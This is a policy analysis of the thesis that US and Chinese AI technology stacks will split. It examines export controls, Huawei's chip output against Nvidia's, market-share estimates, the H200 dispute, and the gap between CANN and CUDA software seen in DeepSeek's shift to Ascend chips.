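# The AI decoupling thesis: will US and Chinese technology stacks split?

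## What the decoupling thesis claims and who disputes it

The AI decoupling thesis holds that the hardware and software behind artificial intelligence will split into separate American and Chinese ecosystems. Its proponents expect US export controls to push the two apart while China replaces American products with its own. These controls require companies to get a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad.

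### The stack and three tests of a split

AI depends on a stack of technologies, each layer built on the ones below it. The bottom layer is the tools and materials for making chips, including the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. The next layer is the chips, which include processors that train and run AI models and memory that feeds data to the processors. Data centres house thousands of these chips, and programming software lets developers use them. The models run on that software, and applications such as chatbots and coding assistants are built on the models.

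Some analysts define the stack more broadly. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, the research firm Rhodium Group counts eight layers, including raw materials, energy, mobile networks and connected devices. Rhodium argues that the usual list of chips, cloud and models makes the United States look stronger than it is, because it omits areas where China is strong, such as magnets, batteries and device manufacturing.

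People who talk about decoupling often don't say how much of it they mean. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, complained of this in the foreword to Bateman's *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”* (2022), a Carnegie Endowment report. Many people in Washington had told him they wanted a partial separation, but it was unclear whether they meant cutting 15 percent or 85 percent of the technological ties between the two countries.

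The claim can be tested for any given layer. A layer has split completely only if each country can make it without the other (supply), each uses only its own version (use), and work made for one country's version fails to run on the other's (compatibility).

Whether AI models have split depends on whether one looks at supply or use. Labs in both countries build strong models of their own, so supply has split, at least if one sets aside the chips those models depend on. Use has not split. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the labs publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. Rhodium Group reports that the price of the best American models is pushing even US companies to move routine work to cheap open-weight models.

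### Early versions of the idea

Schmidt predicted in 2018 that the internet would probably split into Chinese-led and US-led halves. Four years later, he judged that his prediction had come halfway true.

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) offer a theory of how such a division could start. They argue that large economic networks tend to develop hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and cut off rivals that rely on it (the chokepoint effect). Earlier liberal scholars had expected such networks to make countries depend on each other roughly equally, which would make coercion unattractive.

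They tested the theory on two cases. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both monitor the network and cut others off from it. On the internet, the United States could monitor traffic, but it lacked the domestic institutions to force other countries out of the network. If they are right, a government can split off a layer of the AI stack only where the layer has a hub and the government has legal power over it. Advanced chips meet that condition fairly well. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced processors, and US rules reach some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology. Published model weights do not meet it, because users can pass copies to each other without going through a hub.

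In *Introducing a New Paper on Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell also wrote that China and Russia were starting to think systematically about how to prevent others from coercing them, and listed decoupling among the likely results. Jon Bateman (2020), in *On Decoupling*, warned that calls to separate the two economies obscured serious obstacles. By 2022 Bateman accepted that a partial decoupling was "well underway", but worried that it could run out of control as other governments and companies cut ties early to pre-empt the next US restriction, and as each new restriction gave more influence to Americans who wanted stronger ones.

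### US export controls from October 2022 to mid-2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first broad controls on AI hardware on 7 October 2022. According to BIS's later summary in the Federal Register (2023), one set covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and supercomputers, and another covered chipmaking equipment. The chip controls barred sales to China of any processor as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the aim was to stop China from gathering enough chips to develop or run AI models at scale.

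BIS published a second round of controls in October 2023 to close gaps in the first. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the office taking delivery is in another country. BIS restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

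In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors need. The Biden administration added two more rules in its last days. One, which BIS published on 16 January 2025, set out how foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, should check that customers were not diverting chips. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers.

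The Trump administration then loosened the regime. In May 2025 it announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China, and later reversed it, as Brookings recounts in *Middle power AI agency*. According to Phenomenal World (2025), security experts and officials from the first Trump administration wrote to the commerce secretary in protest. On 8 December 2025 the administration announced it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far stronger chip. A rule of 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, put this into practice by having officials decide licences for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal.

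Another rule, issued in September 2025, would have extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. BIS suspended it that November for a year. On 9 November 2026, the *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. One week later, BIS issued its toughest AI rule since Trump returned to office.

### The rule of November 2026

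Until then, a Chinese company could lawfully rent the chips it could not import. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese AI developers therefore rented American chips in data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia. The new rule addresses this remote access. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for a BIS rule.

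Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account of the rule's three main parts.

The data-centre provision regulates the supply of chips but not the contracts for renting computing power. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. For comparison, McGuire estimated that the largest data centre operating in December 2025 had the equivalent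 of about 275,000 H200s, which have the same processing power as H100s but faster memory.

Operators cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because linked data centres count as one. A change of use also needs a licence, so operators cannot import chips for a permitted customer and later reassign them to a Chinese one without one. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt.

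The part on countries adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Deliveries to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports, so American cloud companies can keep building in Malaysia more easily than their local competitors.

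The part on foundries covers chips that Chinese companies design but have made abroad. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, foundries and packaging firms already had to presume that an advanced processor was an AI chip for data centres, and so needed a licence, unless they could show otherwise. A system for vetting designers accompanies this presumption. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption for chips from designers who have not passed the vetting, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. BIS had reason to worry about chips made this way, since TSMC had, by McGuire's account, illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for the Chinese company Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

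BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on publication, on 19 November. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, mistakenly reported for the Associated Press that it took effect on 16 November. Data centres that were already giving Chinese companies significant computing power have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the details.

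The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the Biden administration's export classification for AI model weights. The US government thus tightened its controls on hardware and gave up its only standing category for controlling models on the same day. It had shown in June 2026 that it could still restrict particular models, when an export-control directive required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

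### Four forecasts

The case for a full split starts from what the two governments want. About a week before the first chip controls, Huang and Liang (2022) argued in *China should respond to U.S. Technological Decoupling through staggered opening* that blocking China's technology had become a consensus in Washington that no change of president would undo. They advised Chinese policymakers to stop hoping for a reversal. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described Beijing as trying to do without US chips to force the growth of its own industry. If Washington restricts sales and Beijing discourages purchases, hardly anyone with power is left to defend the trade. Rhodium Group also considers China the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the whole stack.

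People who share this forecast give opposite advice. Huang and Liang wanted China to open further, in stages, and to rebuild selected ties. The Americans whom Bateman calls restrictionists want to cut ties sharply, because they think the relationship favours China. One weak point in the forecast is that Huang and Liang expected a firm American consensus, yet within four years a US president had approved the sale of the H200 to China. Morrison Foerster's lawyers still see a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, though one that moves "in fits and starts". Even a government that wants a separate stack may take many years to build one.

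Jensen Huang, the co-founder of Nvidia, is the best-known advocate of continued trade. He and others in the technology industry argue that tighter controls would speed China's progress towards self-reliance and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. The mechanism is plausible. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) describes how US controls and Chinese incentives have created a captive market for Huawei, to which Nvidia has largely conceded AI chip sales in China. Every developer who moves to Huawei's chips also helps to improve the software for them, and software has long been a reason to stay with Nvidia.

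Economists with no commercial stake in chip sales give other reasons to expect interdependence to last. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) estimate that China is five to ten years away from producing its own versions of the software for designing advanced chips and of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the chips' finest features. China needs both to be independent. Other parts of the supply chain cannot do without China, which limits how far the United States can force it out.

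Huang predicts that China will remain dependent on American technology if the US sells it chips, and will build its own stack if the US refuses. His recommendation to sell makes sense only if Beijing is willing to keep buying, and the evidence on that is mixed. After Washington allowed exports of the H20, China refused to let its companies import it. McGuire, who opposes the sales, thinks the refusal was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. If so, Chinese demand for American chips is real, as Huang's argument requires. But if the refusal was sincere, selling chips may do little to keep China dependent. Nvidia has a large financial stake in the question, since China provided 20 to 25 percent of its revenue before the controls.

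Alicia García-Herrero, an economist who writes for Bruegel, expects chips to split into two ecosystems while AI models continue to pass between the US and China. In a September 2026 column for Caixin Global, she argued that governments can count chips and stop them at a border, but nobody can recall a model's weights once a lab has published them. Restricting access to the leading American labs' unpublished models would not stop the spread either, because developers can train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, a practice called distillation that leaves almost no trace. García-Herrero considers this partial split a bad outcome because both sides pay for duplicate infrastructure and neither gets the security it wanted. Her advice is mainly for Europe, which she says should use its hold over lithography machines as a union rather than leave the matter to the Netherlands, where their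 maker, ASML, is based.

This view fits the condition that Farrell and Newman's theory suggests, since chips pass through hubs and published weights do not. It is less settled for the programming software that connects the chips and the models. Bruegel's analysts found that a plug-in already lets standard AI code run on Huawei's processors, and that the Chinese lab DeepSeek builds its models to run on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. They also found that developers still complained of serious problems with Huawei's software, and they called the outcome uncertain.

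McGuire disagrees on scale, and expects China to have its own AI chips but too few and too weak to rival the American supply. McGuire multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it was likely to make. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, its output came to about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and would fall to 2 percent in 2027. Similarly, Bruegel used data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chip sales, to estimate that Nvidia alone accounts for as much as two thirds of the world's installed AI computing capacity. McGuire recommends keeping the controls and refusing to sell China the H200, arguing that Huawei's weakness shows the controls are working.

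McGuire's forecast is compatible with García-Herrero's, because a stack can be both separate and small. It conflicts with the forecast of Huang, who sees Huawei as a rival that American restrictions are making stronger. McGuire's forecast could be wrong for two reasons. First, it rests on an assumption, made in December 2025, that Chinese factories would stay stuck at an older generation of chipmaking because the controls deny them foreign tools. Second, the calculation measures total computing power, which matters most for training the largest models. McGuire himself says China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and Rhodium Group finds that Chinese companies are concentrating on cheap models that need less computing power to run. China might therefore be able to compete with far fewer chips than the United States, provided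 it can make enough of them.

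## Whether each country can build AI hardware without the other

### How much computing power Huawei can make

Huawei has a larger share of China's AI chip market than any other Chinese designer, so its output is a fair guide to how much AI hardware China can make for itself. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a model of that output. Epoch started with memory because Huawei can't get enough of it. It estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source, how many of the company's Ascend chips each supply would equip, and how much computing power those chips would provide, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

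The median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. About 1.07 million of them will be from the new Ascend 950 series. Each of these has roughly half the computing power of an H100, so they equal about 540,000 H100s. The other 430,000 are older Ascend 910Cs, which add about 340,000 H100-equivalents, for a total of 880,000. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips that year, and its average chip is nearly four times as powerful as an H100, so its total is about 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output is therefore about a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips but less than 4 percent by computing power.

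Huawei's share is at most 6 percent within Epoch's confidence intervals. The least certain input is smuggled memory, which Epoch inferred from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung chips and calls highly speculative. Without any smuggled memory, though, Huawei would make only about 230,000 fewer chips, or 15 percent of the total. The model's starting point, Epoch's estimate that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025, is close to the count by the market research firm IDC of about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China that year, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

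A larger doubt is about the unit itself, because H100-equivalents compare peak operations per second and ignore memory speed, networking and software. Epoch thinks the gap in practice is probably wider, because Nvidia's software is more mature. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which limits some of the work of running a model. Its chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) come to 1.4 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output by bandwidth and about 0.5 percent by computing power.

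### How much of a "domestic" chip is domestic

Epoch's breakdown by memory source gives a rough answer. The last column below multiplies its unit counts by the power of each chip.

| Memory | Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
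| Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled earlier | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |

Foreign HBM goes into 510,000 of the chips, which account for a third of the units but more than two fifths of the computing power. Many of the 910Cs also contain foreign processors. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, both South Korean.

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 750,000 chips with slower memory are a workaround. Running a model involves processing the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generating the answer, which requires fetching data from memory repeatedly. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, where slow memory does less harm, and saved its HBM for the 950DT.

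Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US controls of December 2024, and Epoch expects that supply to run out in 2026. If Huawei then relied on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. That figure excludes chips without HBM, such as the 950PR, because Huawei's published plans include no more of them. The omission matters because the 950PR alone equals about 1.6 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026, and Huawei could change its plans if HBM stays scarce.

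### Lithography and memory

Huawei's chips are weak partly because its manufacturer, the Chinese foundry SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC instead prints each layer in several passes on older machines, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC's process also produces more defects, so large dies fail more often. That is probably why Huawei shrank the two processor dies in each chip from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950.

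Epoch AI expects Chinese substitutes for the advanced machines to arrive only after 2030. Until then, Huawei can make its chips more powerful by putting more silicon in each package or by designing for simpler arithmetic. Huawei has announced a faster schedule that aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations. Somala and Bye (2026), who summarised Epoch's model after that announcement in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still expect Huawei to be around four years behind Nvidia through 2030. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser layers in 2028.

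The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was devoting about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 100,000 in 2028. This would help Huawei a great deal, but Nvidia would remain far ahead. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, the memory gap would fall to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would grow to 9 times, so it would still produce about 100 times as much.

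Epoch also tried assumptions more favorable to China. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get at home, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's. If Chinese memory production grew very fast, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia makes in 2028. The forecast is therefore fairly robust to errors about memory. It is more sensitive to errors about lithography, where it makes the same assumption as McGuire's. Both forecasts would need redoing if China produced a working advanced lithography machine in 2028.

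### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei tries to compensate for its weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack with very fast links. Huawei already sells a 384-chip system and planned to ship the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 chips, in the last quarter of 2026. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the peak computing power of an Ascend 950, so on paper a full SuperPoD matches about 17 racks of B300s.

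Whether it performs that well is uncertain. All 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't build a network like that for thousands of chips, so data travelling between distant chips passes through shared connections that may be congested. Mixture-of-experts models suit this design because each piece of text goes to only a few of the model's many parts and the messages between chips are small. Other work could leave many chips waiting for data.

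Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the network measurements needed to judge the design, and that there are too few results from real workloads to assume it makes up for the weaker chips. Huawei may also have trouble assembling the systems, since Nvidia struggled to manufacture even its 72-chip racks. Bigger systems also don't relieve the chip shortage. Huawei's entire 2026 production would fill about 180 SuperPoDs, for a total of 880,000 H100-equivalents.

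### Which chips Chinese companies use

Although China can make its own AI chips, Nvidia was still the largest supplier to Chinese companies by units in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips, down 44 percent from a year earlier, and 572,000 Huawei chips, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 percent of the market, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent. To reach Epoch's estimate for the year, Huawei would have to make more than 900,000 chips in the second half.

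The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports that IDC did not break down Nvidia's 34 percent market share by product or say whether it includes the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is barred from selling to China. The H200 can account for only a small part of that share, since Beijing reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 of them. The rest were probably weaker cards that Nvidia can still sell to China, chips that got in despite the controls, or both.

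Other published market shares are very different. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) cites the brokerage Bernstein, which put Nvidia's and Huawei's shares roughly level in 2025 and predicted that Nvidia's would collapse in 2026.

| Estimate | Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, units | 2025 | 55% | about 20% |
| IDC, units | January to June 2026 | 34% | 28% |
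| Bernstein | 2025 | about 40% | about 40% |
| Bernstein, forecast | 2026 | about 8% | about 50% |

The figures differ partly because one is a count and the other a forecast, and Bernstein may have measured revenue instead of units. They also depend on which products are included. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication with a research arm, counts only high-end chips for cloud data centres, and expects Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million of these in 2026, up 136 percent. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said the company's share of China's data-centre AI chips has fallen from near monopoly to effectively nothing. This could be true of Nvidia's own sales to data centres even if IDC is right about how many Nvidia chips arrived.

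None of these figures measures computing power. A workstation card and an H200 each count as one unit, so unit counts can't show which country's chips do most of China's AI work. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had passed half of the market, while Nvidia's remained dominant for training the most advanced models.

### The H200 dispute

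In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and it later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the arrangement put a 25 percent tariff on those that passed through the United States on their way to China.

Beijing then set its own limits. In July 2026, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. The officials wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference, or running finished models. By early November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import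 approval* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources.

In H100-equivalents, the chips in Hong Kong come to about two thirds of everything Huawei will make in 2026. McGuire thought China had refused the H20 to get better chips, but the US has since offered better chips and China has still kept most of them out. This suggests that China is willing to give up a lot of computing power for self-reliance, though it could still be holding out for something stronger than the H200.

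On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of this generation to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, though its forecast had assumed no such revenue. These sales were only about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data-centre products that quarter.

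The $2.4 billion in sales looks too small to cover the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips. It would mean a price of $4,000 per chip, a tenth of what Epoch assumes for a B300. Either Nvidia sold most of the chips at another time, it still owns most of them, or the count is too high.

### Orders for weaker cards, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies' orders suggest that they would buy far more American hardware if they could. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Chinese customers ordered more than six million in total. The card is for powerful desktop computers, and US rules allow its sale to China.

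Few of these cards will arrive. Nvidia reportedly told partners that they might get 5 to 10 percent of what they had asked for, and a later Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, puts the figure at 1 percent. The orders may also overstate demand, because buyers who expect to receive a small fraction of their order have a reason to ask for more than they need. Even so, three of China's largest technology companies were trying to spend billions of dollars on second-rate American chips while their government wanted them to buy Chinese ones.

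Prices on the unofficial market support the same conclusion. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. ABC News also mentions several recent smuggling cases. This is good evidence that people smuggle chips and that buyers want them badly, but high prices don't show how many get through. If anything, they suggest that supply falls well short of demand.

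Market shares also leave out the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, so these developers have used more American hardware than sales in China suggest. The November 2026 rule may change that in 2027.

### Tools, materials and components

As ABC News points out, no country can build an advanced AI chip alone. Nvidia doesn't need a Chinese foundry, but it does need TSMC in Taiwan, and it buys memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea as well as Micron in the United States. If the technology stacks split, the American one would include Taiwan and South Korea and depend on their cooperation.

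China depends on other countries most for chipmaking tools. It needs them even for LogicFolding, which Huawei hopes will free it from the limits of lithography. LogicFolding requires machines that align two pieces of silicon and fuse their copper contacts. The leading suppliers include EV Group of Austria and Besi of the Netherlands. Epoch AI found that export controls don't cover most of the tools for joining two layers. They do cover some tools Huawei would need to add a third layer or reduce defects, such as machines that fill vertical connections with copper.

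Chinese companies seem to be buying while they can. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, though Epoch calls this a noisy signal, and not all of the equipment will go to AI chips. Chinese toolmakers are also working on replacements, and Naura unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026. For now, the United States and its allies could obstruct LogicFolding by extending their controls to bonding tools. The Dutch and Austrian governments would have to agree, or Washington would have to apply its own rules to foreign machines.

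The United States depends on China mostly for parts other than chips. Rhodium Group lists magnets and batteries among China's strengths, and data centres need both. Hard drives and cooling fans contain magnets, many of them made with rare-earth metals, and batteries keep servers running when the power fails. In April 2025, China's commerce ministry began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and some of the magnets that contain them, so Beijing can now respond to American controls by tightening licensing.

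Without foreign tools, Huawei would struggle to improve on the chips it makes today. If American companies lost access to Chinese magnets and batteries, they would still have the better chips, but they might have to build data centres more slowly until other suppliers could expand.

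## Whether software and models will separate

### Kernels, CUDA and CANN

Chips are of little use until programmers can run models on them, so software could connect the two hardware ecosystems or lock in the split between them. Most developers write models in a framework such as PyTorch, where one line of code can multiply two huge matrices. The framework passes each operation to a kernel, a small program that performs it on one kind of chip.

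A kernel's speed depends largely on how well it moves data. The matrices don't fit in the small, fast memory beside the chip's arithmetic units, so the kernel cuts them into tiles, shares the tiles among the chip's cores and fetches each one before a core needs it. If a tile arrives late, the core sits idle. The best tile sizes and timing depend on the chip's design, so programmers tune each kernel to a particular chip.

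Nvidia's chips run many threads at once and switch to another thread when one is waiting for data, which hides much of the delay. Ascend chips have separate units for moving data, matrix arithmetic and vector arithmetic, and the kernel itself has to coordinate them, according to *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026). The difference may be shrinking. Shan, Quilici and Chen report that the Ascend 950 also supports threads in their analysis for SemiAnalysis, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (2026).

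CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, provides a language for writing kernels, a compiler and libraries of ready-made kernels. CANN, which Huawei released in 2018, does the same for Ascend chips. CUDA's advantage is that far more people have written and debugged code for it. Huawei began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025 to attract developers.

The experience of AMD, Nvidia's American rival, shows how much work leaving CUDA can take. When DeepSeek published its V4 model in April 2026, AMD's chips could run the large version but produced only one or two tokens (short pieces of text) per second for each user. In less than a month, AMD's engineers raised the chips' throughput more than a hundredfold, almost entirely by replacing generic code with proper kernels. Running the model well without CUDA therefore mainly took expert labour and a few weeks. AMD's trouble also shows that CUDA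 separates Nvidia from its American rivals as well as its Chinese ones.

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026) points out that each new family of models brings operations that someone must adapt to Ascend, so the work of supporting the chips recurs. It also notes that AI agents now write, compile and test kernels from start to finish. If agents become good at this, software will do much less to tie developers to either country's chips.

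### DeepSeek's move towards Huawei's chips

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a leading lab trying to move to Huawei's chips. News reports often say only that it "trained" a model on them, which can mean either pre-training or post-training. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, and it needs the most computing power. Post-training then refines the model, for example by teaching it to follow instructions.

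In the first known attempt, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI recounts that it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. It is unclear from accounts of the episode which stage of training failed. It may have been post-training, since DeepSeek had made R2's predecessor, R1, by post-training an existing model.

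Inference went better. Hours after DeepSeek released V4, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 chips could run it, as Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. Shan and colleagues found that Huawei's CANN and Nvidia's CUDA were the only two software stacks with working support on the first day, and that DeepSeek was already serving some customers from Huawei's chips. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only CUDA had first-day support. DeepSeek may also have used Huawei's chips for some of V4's training, but *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) finds no evidence that it used them for pre-training.

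In June 2026 a team that included Huawei post-trained V4-Pro, DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The team updated all of the model's parameters, according to a Shenzhen government post cited by Feng (2026) in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. The other partners were research institutes and a university campus in Shenzhen. DeepSeek was not among them, so the project is better evidence about Huawei's software than about DeepSeek's plans.

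One of the institutes later published *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which seems to describe the same project and shows how much the software mattered. With the openly available training recipe, the system used 11.67 percent of the chips' theoretical computing power. Better kernels, communication and division of the work raised this to 34.22 percent. Ordinary matrix multiplication already ran well, but V4's new attention mechanism took about a quarter of the computing time while the vector units it relied on were mostly idle for lack of data. So a model was easy to move to Ascend except for its novel parts, which needed months of specialist work or at least a specialist team.

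DeepSeek released its own tools for Ascend on 30 September 2026. Reuters' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei To Develop Chip Programming Tools* (2026) describes them as libraries for computing and for communication between chips. The tools also include a version of TileLang, a language that makes kernels easier to write. 杨's *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used TileLang for most of the operations in V4's training, and that DeepSeek said every TileLang kernel it used in training now had a fast Ascend counterpart. The tools serve both training and inference, but kernels alone don't ensure that a long training run will succeed, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks.

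On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the inference code it uses on Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system was already handling substantial traffic for the V4.1 Flash model. Over two hours, the median user waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin, and the text then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. That is fast, but most of each prompt came from a cache, and the speed each user sees doesn't show how many chips the system used.

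The largest step is still a plan. In November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek would train V5, its next major model, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) adds that the Ascend 950 would be the core hardware for full model training, which presumably includes pre-training.

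Another Chinese company, the food-delivery company Meituan, has already pre-trained a model on Chinese chips. It used more than 50,000 of them to train LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan did not name the chips, but Cunningham infers from their small memory that they were Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar. LongCat performs worse than the leading models.

The remaining question is mostly one of cost. Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the inference work of three to five of Huawei's Ascends, but the training work of eight to ten. Pre-training a model on the scale of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from the lab Moonshot, would take 50,000 Ascend 950DTs about 49 days. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Even if all of them were 950DTs,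 the same run would take about five months. DeepSeek also needs chips to serve its users and run experiments before a final run, so it would probably need a much larger allocation for V5.

### Two verdicts on CANN

In September 2026, Epoch AI judged that CANN "remains years behind CUDA". A month later, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and predicted that DeepSeek would mainly use it by 2028, or even 2027.

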